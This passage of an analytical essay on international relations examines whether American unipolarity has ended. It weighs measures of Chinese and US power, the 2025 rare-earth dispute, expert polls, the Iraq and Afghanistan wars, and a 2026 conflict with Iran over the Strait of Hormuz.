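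Lind also expects bipolarity to force other states to choose a side, but this has happened only in part. Most Southeast Asian countries still try to stay on good terms with both powers, as Lind acknowledged in the interview with Kot. One reason is that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is a major trading partner of the United States and most of its allies, so choosing a side would cost far more than it did in the Cold War.

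### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

In 2025 China used its control of rare earths to make the United States retreat from some of its trade measures. Manufacturers need these metals to make the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

The dispute began in April, when Trump sharply raised tariffs on imports from most countries. China responded with its own tariffs and began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, magnet shortages had stopped some car production in the United States, Europe and Japan. By then, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. In May both governments cut these rates by 115 percentage points, at first for 90 days. After further talks in London in June, China promised to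 issue licenses faster, and Washington lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China.

A second round followed in the autumn. At the end of September, Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On October 9, China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed the right to license products made in other countries if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On October 30, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its blacklist extension for the same period. Washington also halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade.

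China made Washington suspend an export control, a kind of measure that American governments usually say they will not bargain over. But most of what China won was the removal of measures that the United States had introduced that year. American tariffs on Chinese goods were still much higher than in January, the ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips was still in force, and China had won no change in American alliances in Asia. The threat also gave other countries a reason to find new suppliers. In July the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main rare-earth mine in the United States.

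The year 2025 is not a persuasive date for the end of unipolarity, because control of a scarce material can give a country influence far beyond its general strength. Arab oil producers did great damage to the American economy with their 1973 embargo, and none of them was a pole. China's hold on rare earths was also tighter in 2010 than in 2025. In 2010 it mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply and held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. China's GDP was then 41 percent of America's at market exchange rates, and its military spending was 16 percent of America's.

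The size of China's economy let Beijing keep retaliating in 2025 while most other governments were negotiating for lower tariffs. A smaller country with the same mines would have had much more to lose from being shut out of the American market.

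## The argument that unipolarity has not ended

If unipolarity continues, it has now lasted almost 35 years. The scholars who think so accept that China has grown enormously, but argue that GDP and military budgets, the figures most others use, make China look closer to the United States than it is. Brooks and Wohlforth look at advanced weapons and technology, Michael Beckley at what a country has left after paying its own costs, and Pål Røren of Oslo Metropolitan University at the quality of armed forces. The Indian scholar C. Raja Mohan instead relies on how other governments reacted when Washington pressured them in 2025 and 2026.

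### Why wealth turns into military power more slowly

In the 1930s, Germany went from largely disarmed to nearly conquering Europe within a few years, because a country with good factories could soon build good tanks and aircraft. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union could match American missiles despite having a much weaker economy. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that neither is possible now because the best weapons have become too complicated. They cite estimates that aircraft and spacecraft took roughly 5 years to develop in the 1960s and around 10 in the 1990s, and that a combat aircraft now takes 15 to 20 years from research to production.

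Money shortens this process only a little, because engineers learn much of what they need by trial and error. A single bolt out of place can make a stealth fighter visible to radar, and small errors in a jet engine can burn it out. When Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2016, the engines of China's carrier-based fighter were so weak that it could take off only with little fuel or few missiles. China's nuclear attack submarines were about as good as American ones of the 1950s. The armed forces must then learn to use these systems together, which requires junior officers who can make decisions on their own. China's military is highly centralized and gives junior officers little practice at making decisions.

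Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that China has further to go to catch up than earlier rising powers did, because it started further behind the leading state in technology, the military gap was wider, and weapons had become harder to build and use. In 2016 they classed China as an "emerging potential superpower", which put it above Germany, Japan and Russia. Its economy was large enough or nearly large enough to support a bid for superpower rank, but its technology was not advanced enough. In 2023 they described the international system as "partial unipolarity". The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) also concluded that rising powers now find it harder to catch up than their predecessors did.

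### Thirteen weapons systems, royalties and profits

Brooks and Wohlforth measure the military gap in their 2023 article by counting 13 kinds of equipment that support command of the commons, including aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in eight of the 13. It had more than a third in only two, military satellites and the category of cruisers and destroyers. The gap would be wider if the counts took quality into account. They write that China cannot track the 68 American nuclear submarines, while the US Navy can track China's 12 in deep water.

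They distrust research spending and science degrees as measures of technology, because these show what a country puts in rather than what it gets out. They prefer royalties, the payments a country receives from foreigners for the use of its patents and other intellectual property. In their 2016 article, they reported that the United States received $105 billion a year and China less than $1 billion. By 2021 the figures were $125 billion and almost $12 billion. China then stopped catching up, receiving about $11 billion in 2023 while the United States received more than $130 billion, according to World Bank data.

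Their other measure is each country's share of the profits of the world's 2,000 largest companies. American companies earned the largest share in 74 percent of sectors and Chinese companies in 11 percent. In high technology, American companies took 53 percent of all profits, Japanese companies 7 percent and Chinese companies 6 percent. The measure comes from the political economist Sean Starrs, who argued that national accounts are misleading when production crosses borders. An iPhone assembled in China counts as a Chinese export, but Chinese workers earned $10 or less for making it. The American share of high-tech profits has probably risen since 2023. The chip designer Nvidia alone increased its annual profit from about $4 billion to $73 billion in the two years to January 2025.

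Both measures probably understate China's technology. A Chinese company that uses its own patents to make batteries for export earns no royalties. Chinese manufacturers also compete so fiercely on price that an industry can dominate world production while making little profit, as has happened with solar panels. In a long war, production capacity would matter more than profits.

The military lead is also less secure than it was in 2016. China has been narrowing the gap in accumulated spending, which Brooks and Wohlforth consider more important than any single year's budget. China spent about 17 percent as much as the United States on its armed forces between 2000 and 2014, and about a third as much between 2015 and 2024, according to SIPRI's estimates for the later period. In 2011, Monteiro wrote that the American budget for military research and development equaled 80 percent of China's entire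 defense spending. By 2023, it equaled a little under half, based on Brooks and Wohlforth's figure of $140 billion for the American research and development budget.

The table compares China with the United States on the measures used in this debate. The composite score for 2025 is calculated from GDP at market exchange rates, and the wealth figure is a United Nations estimate explained below.

| Measure | Year | China as % of US |
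|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | 2025 | 64 |
| Military spending, market rates | 2025 | 35 |
| Stock of wealth (UN estimate) | 2010 | 22 |
| High-tech profits | about 2023 | 11 |
| GDP × GDP per person, market rates | 2025 | 10 |
| Royalties | 2023 | about 8 |

### Shifrinson on "good enough" technology

Shifrinson's objection to the parity standard also applies to technology. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, an exchange in Foreign Affairs, Shifrinson (2023) pointed out that Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914 but still central to European politics. Britain gained less than Germany from the new industries of the late nineteenth century but remained a pole. In Shifrinson's view, a great power needs only "good enough" equipment, in sufficient quantity to affect major international decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now produces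 many of the world's chips.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that this bar is so low that every system becomes multipolar. China and Russia could have made a decent showing against an American attack even in the 1990s, when everyone agreed that the United States was preeminent. Ukraine has done so against Russia, so it would count as a pole too. The reply is a little unfair, because Shifrinson also requires substantial economic and diplomatic resources. But he gives no figure for any of them, and he thinks that India and Japan deserve more credit than their GDP and military budgets suggest. (A low bar can also keep declining states on the list. Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders (2025), in *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics*, count three great powers, including Russia, although they find that the war in Ukraine has severely eroded Russian capabilities.)

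The Soviet Union remains a difficulty for Brooks and Wohlforth because it was a pole despite its weaker technology. They explain this by its large army in the middle of Europe, its willingness to spend more than a tenth of GDP on defense, and the simplicity of the weapons of the time. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the level of technology a pole needs depends on the kind of fighting it expects to do.

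Cheaper weapons may be good enough near a country's own coast. Burilkov's *The democratisation of asymmetry* describes how precision-guided missiles have spread to groups such as the Houthis in Yemen, who disrupted shipping in the Red Sea despite the Western warships sent there. Posen's definition of the commons leaves out coastal waters, so the Houthis did not challenge American command of the commons. But Taiwan and the South China Sea are close to China's coast, and an American lead in the open ocean might not decide a war over either.

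Brooks and Wohlforth also cite the lack of serious balancing against the United States as evidence of unipolarity, since poles in earlier systems constantly armed and allied against one another. Shifrinson answers that the existence of balancing matters, not its intensity. He adds that Washington would not be recruiting India and Japan against China if it still dominated the world alone. The United States has a defense budget near $1 trillion, but its officials say it can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

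The Heritage Foundation's *An Assessment of U.S. Military Power* (2026) is gloomier still. It judged the American military underprepared for even one major conflict in the Indo-Pacific, while Heritage thinks the country should be able to handle two major conflicts. Heritage has long argued for larger defense budgets, so its warnings need some discounting.

Brooks and Wohlforth agree that the United States is more constrained than it was in the 1990s, but say that observers hold it to a double standard, dwelling on its every failure while being impressed by a rival's small achievements. Although this is fair, the standard of being able to fight two wars at once is still informative because the opponents have changed. In the 1990s the Pentagon planned for wars against Iraq and North Korea, and now a single war with China might be too much. The United States can fail that test and still be the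 only pole, but its lead is much smaller than it was.

### The European Union, influence and interdependence

Brooks and Wohlforth's case against multipolarity is simpler, because no third state comes close to China or the United States. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, objected that they had left out the European Union because it is not a state. She cited IMF figures that put the EU's GDP at $17.8 trillion in 2023, just behind China's $19.4 trillion. The EU's members spent about $214 billion on defense in 2021, compared with $242 billion for China in 2022. The EU also has the world's second-largest reserve currency and more influence over regulation than any state.

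Brooks and Wohlforth replied that a pole must be able to mobilize its resources at all times and in all areas, and that EU members disagree too much about threats to do so. The case against counting the EU as a pole depends more on this argument than it did in 2023, because EU members spent €343 billion on defense in 2024 by the European Defence Agency's count, which is more than SIPRI's estimate for China. But their 27 governments still decide separately when to fight.

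Bilahari Kausikan, Singapore's former top diplomat, criticizes measuring power by resources. He calls Brooks and Wohlforth's claims about American dominance "correct but beside the point", because power now also depends on control of important goods and on informal cooperation. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, Japan led the remaining members in saving it, and China later applied to join. Singapore matters because of its port, banks and oil refineries, though he agrees that calling it a pole would be absurd. He sees multipolarity as partly subjective, depending on how countries perceive and use their choices.

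Brooks and Wohlforth rightly argue that if multipolarity means that many states have choices, then the world has always been multipolar and the word cannot describe any change. Kausikan's examples show that other countries can act without Washington, but they could do so in 1995 too.

Robert Keohane of Princeton accepted most of the description but doubted its usefulness. He argued that in an interdependent relationship, power belongs to whichever side would lose less if the relationship changed, so a country can be strong in one area and weak in another. A count of resources also does not show where a war might start. The United States can deter a Chinese attack on Japan more easily than one on Taiwan, although its total resources are the same. Keohane also thought relations between the United States and China were more dangerous than they had been 20 years earlier. The two governments'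 interests conflict more sharply, they lack the crisis procedures that Washington and Moscow developed after 1962, and politicians in both countries gain by sounding tough.

Brooks and Wohlforth answered that they had never claimed polarity explains everything, and that wars and global problems would be worse without American leadership. The second claim has no bearing on how many poles there are. Their reply does not refute Keohane's point about deterrence, but that point concerns the risk of war rather than how long unipolarity lasts.

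### Beckley's wealth after costs

Beckley argues in "The Power of Nations" (2018) that GDP counts what a country produces without subtracting what it uses up. He distinguishes three kinds of cost: production costs, such as raw materials and pollution; welfare costs, for feeding, housing and caring for its people; and security costs, for policing its territory and guarding its borders. Only what remains is available for power abroad. In the nineteenth century, China had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars, because most of its output went to keeping a huge, poor population alive.

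Nobody has records of all these costs for many countries over two centuries, so Beckley uses the composite measure as a rough substitute. China's score relative to the American one is the GDP ratio squared, divided by the population ratio. In 2025, China had 64 percent of American GDP at market exchange rates and about 4.1 times as many people, so its score was 0.64² ÷ 4.1, or about 10 percent of the American score.

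The United Nations has tried to measure national wealth by adding up buildings and machines, the skills and health of the population, and natural resources. Brooks and Wohlforth cite its estimate that the United States had $144 trillion of such wealth in 2010 and China had $32 trillion. They consider this a much better guide than GDP to the resources a government could draw on in a long rivalry. They also note that GDP ignores environmental damage, which studies put at 3 to 12 percent of Chinese output in the 2000s.

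Subtracting costs is sensible, as the Opium Wars illustrate, but the composite measure supports a weaker conclusion than Beckley draws. China's score at market rates has risen about tenfold from roughly 1 percent in 2006. Its current level is also weaker evidence against China being a pole if the Soviet Union was one, since China's score at purchasing power parity is already well above the Soviet peak. Anyone who uses this measure to show that China is not a pole has to explain Cold War bipolarity by something else, presumably Soviet military effort.

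### Røren's measure of sophisticated forces

Røren counts only military strength as power and treats wealth and population as potential power. In *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024), he introduced a measure of "sophisticated" military capabilities and used it to compare the major powers over time. The measure, which he explained in *Why Unipolarity Is Not Over* for E-International Relations, combines the size of a country's armed forces with its spending per soldier, a proxy for the quality of equipment and training.

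Røren found that the American share of the major powers' capabilities has fallen, but that the United States is still by far the strongest. Russia, Britain and France are far behind it. China is well ahead of Russia and could make the world bipolar if its growth continues, which Røren considers far from certain. He argues that if China's present score were enough to make it a pole, the 1970s would have to count as multipolar, with China as the third pole, and hardly anyone thinks they were.

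Røren was answering Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper. Their paper for the Stimson Center, *Multipolarity is more dangerous than bipolarity for the United States*, relied mainly on measures of income and wealth to argue that the world is already unevenly multipolar. Rich but lightly armed countries such as Japan and Germany are a problem for that approach. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* reaches the same conclusion as Røren by similar reasoning. It treats the economy as a basis for military power and finds that only the United States can project that power worldwide.

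The result depends heavily on how much weight the measure gives to spending per soldier. Multiplying the number of soldiers by spending per soldier gives the total budget, so any difference from SIPRI's comparison must come from weighting spending per soldier more heavily. In 2024 the United States spent about $770,000 per active soldier and China about $155,000. Part of this fivefold difference reflects better equipment, but part reflects higher American pay, which does not make an army more sophisticated. The measure therefore probably exaggerates the American lead over China, though not over Britain or France, where pay is also high.

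The comparison with the 1970s is also less decisive than it looks. A third state might have been as strong relative to the United States then as China is today, yet not have been counted as a pole because the Soviet Union was so much stronger. This is Tunsjø's point about the gap between second and third place. China, by contrast, now has no rival for second place except Russia in military spending.

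### Mohan on tariffs and Venezuela

Mohan (2026) argues in *The Multipolar Delusion* that the world is still unipolar and that talk of multipolarity has made American power less restrained. His definition of a pole is the most demanding in this debate. A pole must project force worldwide, lead in technology, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the system. He concludes that only the United States does all of this, as it has for 35 years.

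Mohan's main evidence is other countries' weak response to Trump's second term. After the tariffs of April 2025, the European Union accepted Trump's terms with little protest because it needed American support in Ukraine. Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and gave Washington a large say in how to spend it. India refused many American demands but avoided a public quarrel. Mohan writes that only China retaliated. He overlooks Canada, which also imposed retaliatory tariffs but dropped most of them within months.

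The European response is especially damaging to Slaughter's case. In trade, unlike defense, the EU negotiates as a single body, and its market is about as large as China's. It had the means to retaliate but gave way, mainly because it depends on the United States for its security.

The tariffs are weaker evidence for unipolarity than Mohan suggests. China used its control of rare earths to make Washington bargain, and no other country did anything similar. One would expect this pattern in a bipolar world, where most states give way to a superpower and the other superpower does not. Mohan answers that China failed to remove most American restrictions on its access to technology, but the Soviet Union never got the United States to lift its Cold War export controls either.

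His second case is Venezuela, where American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. European governments raised few objections. China and Russia, which both had close ties to Maduro, condemned the operation but could do nothing about it. Washington quickly reached an understanding with what remained of his government.

The United States had done much the same in Panama in December 1989, when the Soviet Union still existed. It invaded, captured the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and tried him in Florida. In 1983 it had overthrown the government of Grenada, which was friendly to Moscow. The Soviet Union condemned both invasions but did not stop them. A successful American raid in the Caribbean is therefore possible in either a unipolar or a bipolar world.

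The frequency of interventions is better evidence than any single case. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found that the United States intervened more often after 1990 than during the Cold War. But their data end in 2019, and a country might also intervene more often because its leaders have changed their minds about the use of force.

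Mohan takes American successes as proof that the distribution of power has not changed. Writers who announced the end of unipolarity after Russia invaded Georgia made the same kind of inference from an American failure. Such successes and failures are evidence about influence rather than the distribution of power. Mohan's comparison of resources is more relevant, but it largely repeats Brooks and Wohlforth's earlier argument that China's military lacks the bases, allies and supply networks to fight far from home, and that few foreigners use China's currency.

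Official statements that the world is multipolar are poor evidence that it is, because governments have political reasons for making them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in early 2025 that a world with one superpower was "not normal" and would not last. According to Mohan, the Trump administration likes the idea of multipolarity because it excuses the United States from responsibility for the international order, while China and Russia like it because they want to limit American power. Røren argues in a later article that Russia uses the word "multipolar" to claim major-power status, and that Western governments help it when they repeat the word.

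### The 2023 poll of experts

Foreign Affairs (2023), the magazine that had published Brooks and Wohlforth's article, asked scholars and other experts whether the distribution of power was closer to unipolar than to bipolar or multipolar. Of the 69 who answered, 44 disagreed, 17 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only Brooks, Wohlforth and Yan Xuetong strongly agreed, and Yan explained that he agreed only that the world was becoming bipolar. Counting him among those who disagreed gives 65 percent against and 23 percent in favor, the percentages that Røren cites.

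Those who disagreed also rated their confidence higher, at 8.2 out of 10 on average (counting Yan among them), compared with 6.7 for those who agreed. Those who disagreed included Posen, who devised the concept of command of the commons, and Barry Buzan, from whom Brooks and Wohlforth had borrowed their distinction between superpowers and great powers. Buzan thought the United States had been the only pole briefly, if ever. Keohane also strongly disagreed, which suggests that when he later called Brooks and Wohlforth's description "largely correct", he meant their claims about American strength, not the label.

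The poll is a poor guide to who is right, because the magazine chose whom to ask and the respondents did not share a definition. John Mueller, for example, strongly disagreed because he finds the concept of polarity unhelpful. The poll does show that the case for continuing unipolarity is a minority position among experts, although several who rejected it agreed that the United States remains the strongest country.

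### What would show that partial unipolarity had ended

"Partial unipolarity" has the same fault that Brooks and Wohlforth admitted in their older definition. It allows for a smaller American lead but sets no minimum, so it is compatible with almost any Chinese advance short of parity. However, a decline from the level of the early 1990s does not by itself show that unipolarity is over. The Ideas Letter's *Is the United States in Decline?* points out that America's position in 1992 was artificially high and some decline was bound to follow.

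Their 2016 article comes closer to offering a test. It sets out three stages that China must pass through to become a peer. First it needs a large enough economy, then the technology to build a superpower's weapons, and finally the weapons themselves and the skill to use them together. Brooks and Wohlforth named two signs of the second stage: the ability to mass-produce capable jet engines and to build fairly quiet nuclear submarines.

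China has made clear progress on the first sign. The Pentagon reported that China's J-10 and J-20 fighters had switched from Russian to Chinese engines by the end of 2021, about six years after Brooks and Wohlforth wrote. The engines are probably still worse than the best American ones, but China has improved them faster than Brooks and Wohlforth's emphasis on decades of trial and error would suggest. The second sign is harder to check, because navies keep the noise levels of their submarines secret.

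The count of 13 weapons systems could provide the missing limit for the third stage. One reasonable rule would be that partial unipolarity ends when China has at least half the American level in most of them. Lind found a similar ratio for the typical great power's military budget. The count would still need to be adjusted for quality, since a noisy submarine is less effective than a quiet one.

Such a test could give an answer within about a decade. If major weapons take 15 to 20 years to develop, the programs that China began around 2015 should produce results between 2030 and 2035. According to *US, China, and Russia Integrated Deterrence and Escalation Management*, China plans to have a modernized military by 2035 and a world-class one by 2049. If China is still below a third of the American level in most of the 13 systems in 2035, Brooks and Wohlforth will have been right about how slowly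 wealth turns into military power. If it has passed half the American level in most of them, the system will no longer be unipolar in any useful sense.

China could fail this test and still be a pole, because the Soviet Union might have failed it too. The Soviet navy never had anything like the American carrier fleet. The Soviet Union was a pole largely because it could threaten Western Europe, one of the richest regions in the world. For China, the equivalent would be the ability to dominate Japan and South Korea. The clearest sign that China had this ability would be an American ally in Asia giving up its alliance because it no longer believed that the United States could defend it.

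An article in the Texas National Security Review argues that the military gap between the United States and China has narrowed so much that China could plausibly win a regional clash. Such a defeat, it argues, could undermine America's alliances, much as the Suez crisis exposed British weakness in 1956.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that even conquering Taiwan would not transform China's position, because Taiwan's economy is less than 5 percent the size of China's. By contrast, Germany gained an economy half the size of its own when it conquered France in 1940. Brooks and Wohlforth's view is consistent with measuring power by resources, but it means that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan, the war it is most likely to fight with China, without this disproving their argument. What Japan and South Korea did afterwards would be better evidence of whether unipolarity had ended than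 who controlled Taiwan.

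## The argument that American choices ended it

Some writers argue that unipolarity ended mainly because the United States wasted its position or gave it up, whatever its rivals were doing. The date depends on which decision they blame. Unipolarity lasted a little over 11 years if the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 ended it, nearly 30 if the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 did, and a little over 33 if President Trump's return to office in January 2025 did.

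These writers disagree about what the mistake was. Some think the United States used its power too much, and others think too little. They can therefore see the same decision, such as leaving Iraq, as either a mistake or a correction.

### Krauthammer's warning and Zakaria's verdict

Krauthammer, who had named the unipolar moment, thought the danger was too little ambition. In *Decline Is a Choice* (2009), a lecture published by the Manhattan Institute, he argued that Americans could choose whether their country stayed dominant. Two world wars had exhausted Britain and forced its decline, he said, but the American economy was still the most productive in the world.

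Krauthammer accused President Obama of choosing decline in two ways. Abroad, Obama had canceled missile defenses planned for Poland and the Czech Republic, was hesitating over Afghanistan and had set a timetable for leaving Iraq. At home, Krauthammer argued, new social programs would take money from defense and add to the debt, which would endanger the dollar. European governments could afford large welfare states because American forces protected them, he argued, but nobody would protect the United States. He expected other countries to "fill the vacuum" rather than show similar restraint.

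The lecture was a warning and gave no end date. *Decline is a Choice…That Hasn't Been Chosen*, a reply on Time's website, denied in its title that Obama had made that choice. Krauthammer had misjudged the national mood before. He predicted a revival of isolationism in 1990 and admitted in 2002 that he had been wrong. By May 2010, in a column that Krepon (2010) quotes, he was calling Obama's policy "retreat by design". But Obama had ordered 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan two months after the lecture.

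Some of Krauthammer's predictions came true for a while. Military spending fell by a fifth between 2010 and 2014, and after the last space shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts depended on Russian rockets for nine years. Then the defense budget rose again, and an American company, SpaceX, came to dominate the launch business. The country also became a net exporter of oil, a goal he had wanted it to reach by drilling more. These recoveries support his claim that decline was not inevitable. They also make it hard to date the end of unipolarity by a policy, because a country that still has its resources can reverse the policy.

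The journalist Fareed Zakaria put more of the blame on overreach. In *The Self-Destruction of American Power*, Zakaria (2019) wrote that American hegemony died "sometime in the last two years", meaning between 2017 and 2019. He dated the beginning of the end to Iraq, but thought the greatest error was that Americans stopped paying attention to the world after the Soviet collapse. NBC's broadcasts from its foreign bureaus fell from 1,013 minutes in 1988 to 327 in 1996, and during the financial crises of the 1990s officials knew that Congress would not pay to rescue Mexico, Thailand or Indonesia. In Zakaria's account, Washington still wanted to transform other countries, but cheaply, and Trump then "abandoned the field".

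Zakaria concedes that China's rise would have eroded any hegemon's lead, however skillful its diplomacy, and that American mistakes only sped up the process. He also says the United States was still the most powerful country in the world and was neither bankrupt nor overextended. His date therefore marks the end of American hegemony, the subject of the essay's opening sentence, rather than a change in the distribution of resources.

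### Iraq and Afghanistan

The case for 2003 is that the United States was at the height of its power and chose to use it badly. Zakaria argues that Washington erred by bypassing the United Nations, sending too few troops to occupy Iraq, and then disbanding the Iraqi army and purging the bureaucracy, which helped fuel an insurgency. The Economist's *How America wasted its unipolar moment* similarly concludes that the war on terror improved neither America's standing nor America itself.

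The Iraq War was expensive, but not enough to end unipolarity. The Congressional Research Service put its direct cost at about $815 billion through 2014, or roughly half a percent of American output over those years. That figure leaves out interest and much of the later care for veterans, but no plausible full cost would have made China a second pole. In 2003, China's economy was only about a seventh the size of America's, and its military budget was less than a tenth as large.

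The date is more plausible if power means influence, but Kagan disputed even that in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2007). He found "little measurable change" in what other governments did, apart from their reluctance to help in Iraq. Some had taken the defeat of a friendly government in Spain as a sign that American influence was eroding, but later elections elsewhere brought relatively pro-American leaders to power. Resentment of American power also predated the war: France's foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, was already calling for a multipolar world in the late 1990s, according to a later Carnegie Endowment article (2008).

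Afghanistan is weaker evidence for this argument than Iraq. The government that the United States had supported for almost twenty years collapsed within days, the Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021, and the last American troops left two weeks later. The defeat was humiliating, but a country can lose a war and remain a pole. The United States pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973 and Saigon fell in 1975, yet the world stayed bipolar until the Soviet Union dissolved.

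Leaving Afghanistan also ended the spending on the war there. Only about 2,500 American troops remained at the start of 2021, so the withdrawal barely changed what the United States could do elsewhere. Anyone who dates the end of unipolarity to 2021 also has to explain why China's economy has since shrunk relative to America's at market exchange rates, although the withdrawal did not cause this.

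### Rubio's "anomaly"

On January 30, 2025, ten days into Trump's second term, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the interviewer Megyn Kelly that having a single unipolar power "was an anomaly". Rubio called it a product of the end of the Cold War and said the world was always going to return to having several great powers. He named China and "to some extent Russia". Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained foreign policy, thought it very significant that a secretary of state treated this as a return to normal. (Hillary Clinton had called the world multipolar in 2010, but Parsi doubted that she meant it.)

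The remark does not support a date of 2025, because Rubio was describing something he thought had already happened. He also attributed it to other countries' strength rather than to American decisions. In testimony to Congress, reported in VOA's *Rubio on the Future of US Foreign Policy*, he said that competition with China as a "near-peer" had begun "about 12 or 14 years ago". Counting back from 2025, that would be 2011 to 2013, close to the year China crossed Lind's threshold for military spending.

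Rubio also did not think the United States had become weak. In *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Rubio (2026) called it "the most powerful country on Earth", with the largest economy and the most formidable military in history. The two statements are compatible if, as Mearsheimer and Lind hold, a great power can be well short of parity with the strongest state. They are harder to reconcile under the parity standard.

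In 2025, Washington changed the role it wanted to play in the world. Prytherch (2025), in *Marco Rubio's Multipolar World*, read the interview as giving up the responsibility for the rest of the world that earlier governments had assumed, while still promising to stop China from becoming the most powerful country at American expense. The United States intended to use its power differently, but that power was much the same in the month after Trump's inauguration as in the month before.

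### The war with Iran

The war that began in 2026 is a better test than Iraq, because the United States chose to fight it after China had become much stronger. On February 28, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. They destroyed much of its air defenses and missile arsenal and struck its nuclear facilities, but Iran used missiles, drones and mines to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Oil prices surged, and the war had killed thousands by mid-April, according to RTÉ.

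Two agreements failed to settle the conflict with Iran. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, but Iran soon closed the Strait of Hormuz again while Israel was bombing Lebanon (Fortune, 2026). In June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum that declared the war over and the strait open. It was vague on important points and left Iran's nuclear program for later talks (Al-Monitor's *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?*, 2026). Iran announced another closure within days. By July 9 the truce had broken down, and reopening the strait had become a central American aim (Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz*, 2026). Another pause followed in August, but the 60 days set aside for negotiations ended that month without a settlement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

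The Strait of Hormuz was still in dispute in early December. In late November, Iran ordered it closed further while Qatar tried to revive peace talks (Euronews, *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks*, 2026). On December 6, Iran's state broadcaster said Washington had to choose between continuing the war at growing cost and accepting seven Iranian conditions (Press TV, *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma*, 2026).

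Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, see the war as evidence that the United States has lost its margin for error. They argue that the only pole can get away with mistakes because no rival is strong enough to exploit them on a large scale. Once such a rival exists, each mistake does more damage. They point out that the United States moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles set aside for a war in the Pacific. Higher oil prices enriched Russia. China presented itself as a force for stability, and its foreign minister held 26 phone calls with other governments in the weeks around the April ceasefire.

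The missiles are the most important item on this list because they are a resource and will take years to replace. The others are weaker evidence. Russia also profited from high oil prices in the years after the invasion of Iraq, when few people doubted that the world was unipolar, and phone calls required very little of China. China has not used the American missile shortage as an opportunity to attack Taiwan, although the shortage could still affect the course of a war there.

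The war also supports the opposite reading. The United States has fought for months on the other side of the world, and no other country has tried to stop it by force. China was the main buyer of Iran's oil before the war and relies heavily on the Gulf for the rest of its supply, but it has not broken the American blockade of Iran or reopened the strait. UANI, an American group that campaigns against the Iranian government, reports in its *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) that the blockade has sharply reduced Iran's oil exports. The US military has also overseen scores of ship-to-ship transfers to keep other Gulf oil moving, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of Reuters reporting. A second pole with worldwide reach would presumably have protected its own fuel supply.

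This reading is stronger on global military reach, and it is consistent with Posen's view that coastal waters lie outside the commons. It does not prove that the world is unipolar, since the Soviet Union did not fight to protect North Vietnam from American bombing or the mining of its harbors in 1972. Gvalia and Lebanidze are more persuasive about the strain of fighting in one region while deterring China in another, but that strain is great because China has grown. If the margin for error disappeared, it did so when China became strong enough to exploit American mistakes, before the 2026 war drew attention to the change.

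### Allies as a resource

Quarrels with allies matter more for dating the end of unipolarity if allies are part of American power. Gvalia and Lebanidze think they are, and call the neglect of alliances "a subtraction from relative power". They cite Trump's threats against Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, and his statement that the United States will not defend allies who "don't pay". CISAC's *The Self-Inflicted Demise of American Power*, from his first term, made similar complaints, citing his description of NATO as obsolete and his tariffs on European steel and aluminum.

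Charles Kupchan writes in *Between Two Orders* that the United States and its democratic allies produced almost 70 percent of world GDP after the Cold War. The United States alone produced about a quarter, so its allies' combined economy was considerably larger than its own.

The usual measures of polarity do not count allies' resources as American, because they compare states one at a time. Germany's factories count toward Germany's total regardless of its relations with the United States. If an ally became neutral, the American share of world GDP would stay the same, and China would gain nothing directly. A coalition against China would be weaker, but these measures do not use coalition strength to determine whether the world has one pole or two.

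Losing bases would reduce the United States' own military power, since it would find it much harder to fight in East Asia without airfields and ports in Japan. Losing enough of them could eventually affect polarity by Monteiro's standard, which depends on distant operations. Gvalia and Lebanidze say that Gulf governments began to hedge after Iran attacked them for helping American forces. This hedging is a warning sign, but it falls well short of expelling those forces.

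So far the United States has lost more goodwill than resources to these strains. In April 2026 Trump told NATO to stay away from the Strait of Hormuz (FOX 4's *Iran latest*), yet by July European countries were offering to help clear it of mines (The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). No treaty ally has left its alliance. The danger may be greater in the long run. Krauthammer believed that other states had never formed a coalition against the United States because they considered it benign, and threatening an ally's territory is an obvious way to change their minds.

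### Whether a state can give up being the only pole

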